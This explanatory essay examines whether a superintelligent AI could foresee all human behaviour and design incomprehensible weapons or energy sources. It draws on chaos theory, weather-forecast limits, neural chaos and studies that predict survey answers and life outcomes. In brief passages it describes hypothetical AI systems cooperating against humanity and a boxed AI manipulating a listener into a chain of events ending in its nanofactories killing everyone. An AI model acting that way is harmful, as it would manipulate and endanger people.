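# Whether an AI system could anticipate all human behaviour and design weapons and energy sources beyond human comprehension

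## The claim and what each part of it means

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A strong claim about such a system is that it could anticipate all human behaviour and design weapons and energy sources beyond human comprehension. This combines three claims, about prediction, invention and what people can understand, and some could be true while others are false. For example, a system might design a better reactor than any engineer has managed but be unable to predict whom a particular person will marry. Engineers might also be able to understand the reactor once they had the drawings.

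The parts of the claim come from different writers, most of whom word them more cautiously. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. As one consequence, they foresee AI strategists that simulate thousands of plans and build "accurate predictive models of other key players' behaviour". Key players are a small part of humanity, and an accurate model can still be wrong fairly often. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of rival outlooks, describes a bolder belief that a mind faster and better than a human one could probably take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. That belief is about control rather than prediction, since a machine that could talk someone into something would not necessarily know what that person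 would have done if left alone.

On weapons, MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, nuclear arsenals many times larger than today's, and atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects by guiding the motion of single reactive molecules. These are alarming but intelligible. They add that the list leaves out technologies nobody has yet imagined, "which might be most of them". But failing to imagine a technology in advance doesn't mean people can't understand it later. Nobody in 1800 imagined the transistor, and undergraduates now learn how it works in a few weeks. The energy part of the claim is similar. The Week's *The god in the machine* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will unlock nuclear fusion, and physicists have long known why fusion releases energy.

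The strongest version of "beyond comprehension" appears only in popular writing. The blog Wait But Why (2015) compared people facing a superintelligence to a chimpanzee that can never understand that anyone builds skyscrapers. It said people would fail to grasp what the machine does "even if the machine tried to explain it to us", but supported this only with the analogy. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Gizmodo that if people could predict what a superintelligence will do, "we would be that intelligent ourselves". His point, which is easily confused with the blog's, is about people predicting the machine rather than the machine predicting people. It also leaves open whether people could understand a solution once it was found, which is usually easier than finding it.

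Leahy, Alfour and colleagues come closest to the whole claim in *The Compendium*, an online document about the risk of extinction from AI. They expect AI to reach levels at which it is "best described as a god compared to humans". This phrase compares power and does not commit them to the view that AI would foresee every human act. None of these writers makes the combined claim that AI could anticipate all human behaviour and design weapons and energy sources beyond human comprehension.

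### What counts as superintelligence

Most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ..." (quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). He left open how it would be built and whether it would be conscious. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that he also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and have no use outside it. A superhuman weapons designer of that kind might be very bad at predicting human behaviour.

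*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are researchers, defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", which include military and scientific ones. This definition drops Bostrom's qualifier "virtually". Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets the most concrete bar. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. They say that even such a system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". None of these definitions implies perfection, only that the system is far better than people within the limits of physical law.

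Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience* uses a much stronger definition of superintelligence, as arbitrarily high cognitive ability with as much computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics. This definition is useful for proving limits even if nobody expects to build such a machine, because whatever it cannot do, no less capable machine can do either. But some of what it can do may be far beyond a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

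AIXI is a mathematical idealisation of an intelligent agent, which Genewein and colleagues treat as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, revises the weights with each observation, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. No agent does better on average across all computable worlds, weighted in this way, but another agent may do better in a particular world. AIXI's predictor also has to learn from observation and still makes mistakes, though fewer on average than any rival would. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the starting weights because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are likelier than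 complex ones. If they are right, AIXI is the best possible predictor only in a rather narrow sense.

### Laplace's intelligence

The idea of foreseeing everything is much older than AI. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave it its classic form in 1814. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English translation) describes a hypothetical intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe, and can analyse all these data. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace included human behaviour in this, because he held that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that a choice without a cause is an illusion. He introduced the intelligence to explain why people, who "will always remain infinitely removed" from it, have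 to rely on probabilities.

Laplace's intelligence has complete data and unlimited power to analyse them. Superintelligence, even in Heninger and Johnson's sense, supplies only the analytical power. The difference matters for election polls in the United States, which Dominitz and Manski report now commonly have response rates below 2 per cent. Polling more people at the same rate reveals nothing about those who never answer. Learning about them requires another kind of data, such as official records, or an assumption, which greater intelligence cannot make true. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the present type of AI will beat people at problems like this. A machine with access to better records might, but much of the improvement would come from the records. Heninger and Johnson also stress that in a chaotic system even tiny gaps in the data grow until they ruin the forecast.

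### Four scales of prediction

"Anticipate all human behaviour" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose behaviour, which acts, how far ahead and how precisely.

| Prediction | Whose behaviour | Which acts | How far ahead | How precisely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's vote | One named man | His choice of party | A week | One of a few options |
| Brandt's words | One named man | All he says on a given day | A year | Word for word |
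| National turnout | Everyone entitled to vote | Voting or staying at home | A week | Within one percentage point |

A man's sister could probably guess how he will vote, because there are few options, the day is near, and he has voted before. His exact words a year from now are much harder to predict. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point, which is a low estimate, there would be a trillion possible twelve-word sentences, and which one he says may depend on who calls him that morning.

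Turnout covers far more people than either and may be the easiest of the three to forecast well. Suppose each of ten million voters goes to the polls with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. A forecaster who knows only that probability will often be wrong about Brandt, but the standard deviation of national turnout is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000,000), or about 0.015 percentage points. Real voters are not independent. A storm or a scandal moves many of them at once, and the resulting errors do not average out. The example shows only that forecasting crowds well is no evidence of being able to forecast individuals.

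The strong claim is the most extreme on all four scales, since it says that an AI system could predict every act of every person exactly, however far ahead. One kind of act that no machine could foresee would refute it. Weaker claims are a matter of degree, so assessing them requires a measure of how well a system predicts behaviour.

A common measure is explained variance, written R², the share of the differences between cases that a prediction accounts for. Suppose turnout in four towns was 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The average is 65. Someone who guesses 65 every time misses by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, and the squares of these errors add up to 500. A model that predicts 60, 65, 65 and 70 misses by 10, 5, 5 and 10, with squares adding up to 250. Then

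R² = 1 − 250/500 = 0.5.

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. A really bad model can score below 0. At an R² of 0.5, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) has shrunk from 11.2 points to 7.9, which is a reduction of less than a third rather than half. The strong claim requires an R² of 1 for anything about people that one can count or measure, while a much weaker claim would need only a value well above what human forecasters reach.

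### Three questions about an invention

A new weapon or energy source can exist only if physics permits it and someone can build it. Whether people can understand it is a separate question. Fusion, for example, powers the sun, and physicists can explain it, but it has been hard to build a plant that produces more energy than it consumes at a price anyone would pay. No AI system, however intelligent, could design a working machine that produces energy from nothing, because physics does not permit one.

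Genewein and colleagues include two kinds of limit in their list of constraints on a superintelligence. Some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot be made with finite space and energy, and those that can be made still take time and materials. They admit that such general limits can rarely be used to determine whether a particular invention is achievable. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow AI researchers down, but they think the delay would not prevent a century of progress in a decade.

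Comprehending a design means being able to say why it works and what it would do if conditions changed. People may lack that understanding only for a time, such as a year, or until someone explains the design well. In the strong sense, a design is "beyond human comprehension" only if people could never understand it, whatever help they got. This is a claim about human minds at least as much as about machines.

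### The strong claim and the weak claim

AI systems in December 2026 are superhuman at many tasks but do not yet meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set. They report that AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and have proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers. AI systems have also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Most of these feats are in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the result, and none is a forecast of human behaviour or a new source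 of energy. AI systems remain weak at continuous learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

The strong claim is that a superintelligence would foresee all human behaviour and that people could never understand its designs. The weak claim is that AI predicts and invents much better than people do. Evidence against the strong claim often doesn't count against the weak one. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but concludes that they hardly restrict what AI could do, because nothing suggests that people are already close to them. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point with the example of an AI that imitated ten trillion unusually clever people, each working at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but it would still be far more capable than humanity.

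AI systems could also be dangerous without meeting the strong claim. The Cold Takes blog essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* assumes AI systems with only "human-like research and planning abilities" and considers what would happen if they worked together against humanity. Something like a mild form of the comprehension problem already exists. Institutions have begun to delegate judgement in areas such as military logistics and financial risk to systems "whose reasoning they cannot fully examine" (*Automation Without Understanding*, 2026).

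## Chaos and how far ahead anything can be predicted

Any real forecaster, however intelligent, starts from measurements that contain some error. Often this does little harm. Someone who misjudges a train's position by a hundred metres will still be wrong by about a hundred metres an hour later, if they have the speed right. In a chaotic system, small initial errors grow exponentially. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that this can happen in simple equations for a moving fluid that contain no randomness.

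### The horizon formula

Suppose that the initial error is δ and that it grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it has become δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ. Setting δe^(λT) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in time 1/λ, and doubles in about 0.7 of that time. If Δ is the error from guessing the long-run average, T is the prediction horizon.

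In the formula, the horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even a large gain in precision extends it only modestly. Measuring a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 14 error-growth times, however long the horizon was before. If the growth time is one day and the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one, the horizon is 6.9 days. The millionfold improvement extends it to 20.7 days, and adding another two weeks would require another millionfold improvement. A more intelligent forecaster might build better instruments, but its intelligence would not change λ, which is a property of the system.

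A longer record of observations doesn't solve the problem either. Judd and Smith (2001), in *Indistinguishable States I*, considered a forecaster with a perfect model of a chaotic system and an infinite record of past observations. If the observations are noisy, the forecaster still cannot tell the true present state apart from a set of other states, so the best possible forecast is a probability distribution. No method can remove the remaining error given those observations.

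### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through an example in which the limit on prediction comes from atoms. The idealised, frictionless table has three round disks of radius R = 2 cm at the corners of a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing among the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose two parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at the two points of impact differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the two paths are at least 2L/R × d apart, which is 5d on this table. The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

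If the initial error is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom, after 12 bounces it is 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one path may strike the next disk in the centre while the other misses it. A player who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces, so a millionfold improvement in precision adds fewer than nine bounces.

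Better engineering cannot push the limit much further, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Beyond a certain precision, measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain, so the path still becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. Doing the whole calculation in quantum mechanics does not help either. Heninger explains that the wave describing the ball spreads out as fast as the error grows in the ordinary calculation, so the quantum calculation gives only probabilities for where the ball will be.

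Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger attributes this to experts catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that a table with no player cannot show a limit on skill. The commenter is right, but the objection doesn't remove the limit on predicting the path of an untouched ball.

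### The weather

People have more practice forecasting the weather than any other chaotic system, and it may have a stricter limit on prediction than the formula implies. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz proposed that some fluids obey deterministic laws but are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". In his theory, as *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises it, errors in small features double faster than errors in large ones, and they spread from small features to large ones.

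Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes five days to spread from storm systems to the whole atmosphere, two and a half days to reach storm systems from features half their size, and half the previous time at each smaller size. The total can never exceed ten days, however small the features the forecaster observes. In the horizon formula, every tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same amount of time, but in Lorenz's argument each gain adds less than the one before, and the horizon stays finite even if the initial error shrinks towards zero. Tim Palmer and his co-authors call this *The real butterfly effect*, to distinguish it from ordinary sensitivity to the starting state.

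Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere behaves like this. In *Butterfly effects*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today, Roger Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng argued that friction between molecules damps out disturbances as small as a butterfly's wingbeat. Palmer (2024) replied that their model was plausible but heuristic, and that no rigorous proof or disproof exists. He also cited recent turbulence research suggesting that even the motions of single molecules may affect large circulations within a finite time. Present forecasts are limited by much larger gaps in observation. In a lecture reprinted as *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), Lorenz remarked that whole thunderstorms can go undetected between weather stations.

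Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit for weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so the limit depends on the size of the starting errors. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used modern models to estimate that reducing starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend forecasts by at most five days. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) records that Žagar and Szunyogh disputed their method.

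Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested directly for a limit. They ran ICON, a physics-based model, from sets of almost identical starting states, and varied the differences between those states from the full uncertainty of present observations down to a thousandth of it. As the differences shrank to about a tenth of present uncertainty, the horizon lengthened as the formula predicts. Shrinking them further brought smaller gains, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days, though the exact figure depends on how much error one tolerates.

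They then repeated the experiment with six AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather. Such models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures of accuracy. Several, including Pangu-Weather and Aurora, showed no levelling off, which would suggest that better data could extend a forecast for ever. Others levelled off, but only because of numerical noise, probably from rounding errors on graphics processors. In two models the noise vanished on an ordinary processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found a similar fault in AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. It was clearest in NeuralGCM, where small-scale differences that should have grown quickly shrank during the first few hours.

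Either the atmosphere has no fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, or the AI models have failed to learn that limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for the second explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained twelve networks of identical design on a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but did not show the butterfly effect, in which small errors grow rapidly. A network given all the data did show it, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

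Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, but errors grow much faster in the version that uses one-hour steps, which is useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that coarse data let a model learn the average effect of small, fast motions without inheriting their errors. They add that disagreeing with a physics-based model does not by itself make an AI model wrong. However, an AI model that shows no limit on how far ahead it can predict is weak evidence that the atmosphere has no such limit.

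This matters for Vonich and Hakim's challenge to the two-week figure, the boldest so far, because they used GraphCast, an AI model that also lacks rapid small-scale error growth. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast reproduced the weather that actually followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary measurement errors and cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 cases fitted to 32 days of weather, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is probably at least this predictable on large scales, and that small-scale errors may affect those scales only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already suggested that large-scale errors often limit regional forecasts.

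However, Vonich and Hakim needed the following weeks' weather to find their starting states, and they have no method of finding them in real time. Some of the adjustment also made up for GraphCast's own faults, since the new starting states cut the error at four days by 62 per cent in GraphCast but only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. When they fitted the starting state to only 14 days of weather, errors after day 14 grew at the ordinary rate and caught up with those of normal forecasts near day 30, roughly as one would expect from two weeks of hindsight followed by a two-week forecast. Their result weakens the case that two weeks is a natural limit, but it doesn't provide a way to forecast the weather a month ahead.

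The strong claim fails whoever is right about this. The slowest error growth in these studies is a doubling every 5.8 days, in Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts. Even at that rate errors double 63 times in a year, which multiplies them by about 10¹⁹. To forecast a temperature to within one degree a year ahead, a machine would have to know today's temperatures to within 10⁻¹⁹ degrees. The random motion of molecules makes the temperature of a cubic metre of air fluctuate by hundreds of millions of times more than that. Whether Brandt opens an umbrella at noon a year from now depends on whether it is raining, and a machine that cannot foresee the rain cannot foresee the umbrella. (Steering the weather would be a different ability.)

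### The brain

It is harder to say how much unpredictability Brandt's own brain adds. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), by Heninger and Johnson, draws largely on a 2003 review by Korn and Faure and finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at every scale. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre allow steady, periodic or chaotic activity. Experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour, though some used stimulation that no living squid would encounter. One neuron in the spiny lobster operates close to the boundary between periodic and chaotic firing.

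Connecting neurons can create chaos or suppress it. In coupled neurons from a guinea pig's brain, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, but some neurons that are chaotic alone become regular in a network. A flickering light can also make the retinas of salamanders and people respond chaotically. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. Activity in a rabbit's olfactory bulb, which processes smells, is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

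Evidence about the whole brain is much weaker. Electrodes on the scalp record millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or just noise. Epileptic seizures, however, are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

For the random motion of atoms to change what a person does, the disturbance would have to grow through proteins, neurons and networks without being averaged away. A digital computer prevents such growth because its circuits keep every bit at either 0 or 1. Heninger and Johnson argue that no level of the brain is always free of chaos in this way, but they admit that an unbroken chain from atoms to behaviour is hard to demonstrate. The question is still open, and the eye offers evidence both ways. A single photon can trigger a light-sensitive cell in the human retina, which shows that the eye can amplify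 an extremely small event. But the retina also filters out such events, since it doesn't seem to send a signal to the brain until close to ten photons have arrived.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) goes further and says that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within a second. This seems too strong. The paper bases the claim on an error-growth time that is typically less than a second, but the prediction horizon is that time multiplied by ln(Δ/δ), where Δ is the tolerable error and δ is the initial error. At the rate measured in seizures, a copy whose initial error was a thousandth of the tolerable one would last for ten doublings, or 3 to 5 seconds, which is still very short. After that, the copy would no longer match the brain's exact pattern of firing, but many patterns may lead to the same spoken word.

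### Prediction without exact paths

Heninger and Johnson concede that their argument may seem to rule out the predictions people make about one another every day. They answer that some behaviour doesn't depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, and that a chaotic system can have stable statistics even when its exact path is unpredictable. Lorenz (1975) similarly distinguished weather from climate, which he defined by the statistics of the atmosphere's states over a long period. No one can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Brandt's habits may be predictable in a similar way. But Heninger and Johnson warn that a brain's statistics might themselves change chaotically, in which case even this kind of forecast would fail.

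*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online reply to arguments of this kind, also holds that a superintelligence could outwit humanity without being omniscient. It adds that if unpredictable systems made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either, and that there is no reason to assume people have already found most of the world's regularities. Heninger and Johnson don't really disagree. They contrast pinball with chess, where computers have far surpassed people, and they doubt Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's suggestion that people with narrow AI tools could compete successfully with a superintelligence.

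Chaos rules out one popular story about AI. In Heninger and Johnson's version, a machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends with the machine's nanofactories killing everyone. To plan this, the machine would have to foresee every event in the chain, including the actions of many people and probably the weather. A machine that could watch events and adjust its plan would need much less foresight.

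Chaos does not rule out accurate forecasts of behaviour that is near in time, habitual or insensitive to small disturbances. Brandt's vote next week may be all three. Chaos theory also does not give the R² a machine could reach in predicting people. Researchers can learn that only by testing predictions against what people do.

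## How accurately individual people can be predicted

The easiest behaviour to predict should be a choice among a few options, made in a laboratory by someone whose previous choices are on record. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) put 160 psychological experiments into plain text, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and used them to train an AI model, also called Centaur, to predict what a participant would do next. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model, and trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original ones.

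Centaur was trained on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested on the rest. Each model gives a probability to every option, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the option the person chose. Centaur's typical probability for that option (a geometric mean, converted from the published scores) was about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists use for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It was the best general predictor of laboratory choices in these tests, but its predictions of a person's next choice were still quite uncertain, even though it had that person's earlier choices.

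Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments absent from its training data. In one, participants learned by trial and error which first move tended to lead to a reward. The training data presented this task as a story about spaceships in search of treasure, and the new version was about magic carpets. In another experiment, participants chose among three options with unknown payoffs. The training data included no tasks of this kind with three options. Centaur typically gave the choice a participant actually made a probability of 60 per cent in the magic carpet task and 66 per cent in the three-option task. It again predicted choices better than both kinds of rival.

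Binz and colleagues deliberately left logical reasoning out of Centaur's training. In that field, the typical probability Centaur gave to a person's actual answer was only 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent for plain Llama. The problems came from the American law school admission test, whose questions normally have five options. If these did too, giving each option a probability of 20 per cent would have scored slightly better than Centaur.

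Critics mostly dispute what Centaur's success means for psychology. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition", because it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. They argue that it could learn to reproduce behaviour that serious theories of the mind rule out, such as memories becoming easier to recall as time passes, as well as real behaviour. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the spaceship task but no training on it. Some of these models fitted people's choices almost as well as Centaur did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

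A forecaster can be accurate without knowing the right mechanism, as astronomers were when they predicted eclipses long before anyone had a theory of gravity. But if a model has learned only regularities, there is little reason to trust its predictions where those regularities might change. Most of life differs from a laboratory task more than a task about magic carpets differs from one about spaceships.

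### Agents built from interviews

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly tried to predict how people will answer surveys. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also took a personality test, played games for real money and filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview transcript and had it answer the same questions the way that person would.

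The most commonly quoted figure from this work, 85 per cent, comes from its first version. As Ahn, Mao and Lee explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is a lower standard than 85 per cent accuracy, because people are not very consistent. If someone repeats 80 out of 100 answers and an agent matches 68, the agent scores 68/80, or 85 per cent, despite getting 32 answers wrong.

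In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a rewritten version, with a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5) and more comparisons.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent given age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
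| Model trained on other participants' answers as well | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer requires no knowledge of the person, yet it scores 75 per cent on the relative scale. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that score and people's own consistency each method closes. The interview alone closes half of the gap, the interview and survey together two thirds, and the specially trained model nearly four fifths. These are real gains in knowledge about individuals, and they don't require much talking, since agents given a random fifth of the transcript still matched 67.1 per cent of answers.

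A better model could in principle predict people's survey answers more accurately than they repeat them. Someone who gives their usual answer nine times out of ten will match their own earlier answer only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), because either of the two answers may be the unusual one. A forecaster who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time.

The interviews did not help with the games, in which participants decided, for example, whether to cooperate with another player or what to contribute to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with interviews and surveys missed the real choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The agents played too much like the earnings-maximising actors of economic theory. What people say about themselves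 seems to be a better guide to what they will say next than to what they will do with money. (Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though the data collection came first.)

Results were weaker for predictions further ahead. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used answers that members of a Dutch survey panel had given before 2023 to predict answers the same people gave later. The best agents matched about 53 per cent of the later answers, compared with 48 per cent for a model given no information about the person. The agents were most accurate on questions that most people answer alike and least accurate for people whose answers were unusual.

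### Separating the person from the question

High scores on such tests can come from knowing how people usually answer each question rather than how a particular person differs from them. Ahn and colleagues separate these two kinds of knowledge by splitting each answer into parts. The first part is the item mean, the average of everyone's answers to the question. The rest is the person's deviation from that mean, which combines noise with a stable signal that would recur if the person answered again. The stable signal consists of the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others and a remainder specific to that person and question.

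Suppose survey respondents rate how strongly they support spending more on railways, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer is 60. Brandt says 90, then 80 when asked again four weeks later. If he could answer afresh many times, his answers would average 84. Across all questions, he tends to answer 4 points higher than other people.

| Part of the answer | First survey | Four weeks later |
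|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 60 | 60 |
| Brandt's general tendency | +4 | +4 |
| His view of railways in particular | +20 | +20 |
| Noise | +6 | −4 |
| Brandt's answer | 90 | 80 |

A language model given Brandt's age, job and opinions on other subjects predicts 62, which is 28 points below his first answer of 90. Six of those points are noise, which no method could have predicted from stable facts about him. The other 22 are the gap between the model's prediction and his long-run average of 84, which a better forecaster could have closed. For the second survey, his first answer would have been a much better guide than the model, missing by 10 points instead of 18. His long-run average would have missed by 4.

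In reality nobody knows Brandt's long-run average, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the shares from a large group of people who answered the same questions twice. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, only the stable signal can make the two sets of deviations rise and fall together. Their correlation is therefore equal to the stable share of the variance:

r = Var(stable) / [Var(stable) + Var(noise)].

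The correlation (r) between people's deviations in two surveys about four weeks apart was 0.612, based on 2,057 people and 49 questions. So 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. The stable part included 54.8 percentage points specific to particular questions and only 6.4 from people's general tendencies. Most of what makes Brandt different from other people in a survey is a long list of separate opinions, and knowing some of them may not help much in predicting the others.

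In four datasets, the models' predictions explained only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variance in deviations. Even these figures are slightly generous, because Ahn and colleagues used a squared correlation, which does not fall when a model makes every deviation too small or too large. By ordinary measures, the item mean alone was more accurate than the models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The predictions did contain some information about individuals, however. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the explained share in one dataset fell from 4.4 per cent to almost zero.

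Most of the variance the models missed was stable, so better methods could still gain a great deal. In the dataset with repeated answers, the model explained 5.3 per cent of the variance, while about 56 per cent was stable signal it missed and 39 per cent was noise. People's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of the signal that belongs to particular questions, and the language model recovered about 10 per cent. Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts from a weighted sum of the facts on record. Using the same personal records, it explained 15.4 per cent of the deviations, nearly three times as much as the language model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the regression could also learn from other participants' answers to the question, but it shows that the records contained more predictive information than the language model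 used.

Several obvious changes did little to improve accuracy. In one dataset, adding a full record of a person's earlier surveys raised the explained share from 2.2 per cent, with demographic facts alone, to 4.4 per cent. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better with the full record than the older GPT-4.1. Further training on human answers (fine-tuning) made GPT-4.1's predictions almost as varied as real people's answers, but less accurate for each individual.

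Park and colleagues' rewritten study used a newer model than any of these, and it beat guessing the most common answer by 13.5 points. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the content of the records probably matters too. Park and colleagues found that participants stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions in their interviews and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Similarly, Ahn and colleagues' model recovered 13.4 points of question-specific signal on questions about government policy but only 0.4 points on the others, although people's views were about equally stable on both. The researchers could not tell whether the records lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them. Either way, a model would predict Brandt's view of railways much better if his records included a complaint about a late train.

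Even a model that captured all the stable signal would make substantial errors. At an R² of 0.612, its typical error would be √0.388, or 62 per cent, of the error from giving everyone the average answer. The signal was stable only over about four weeks, and some of it would presumably change over ten years.

### Life outcomes

Predictions of what will happen to people over several years have been less accurate still. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report on the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest they held in 2017. The contest used data from a study of 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, tested the children and visited their homes, collecting 12,942 variables per family by the time the child was nine.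 Contestants saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half.

None of the 160 teams predicted any outcome accurately. The best R² was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship. It was about 0.05 for eviction, the child's perseverance, a parent or other carer losing a job, and a carer taking part in job training. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11 per cent, and an R² of 0.05 by less than 3 per cent.

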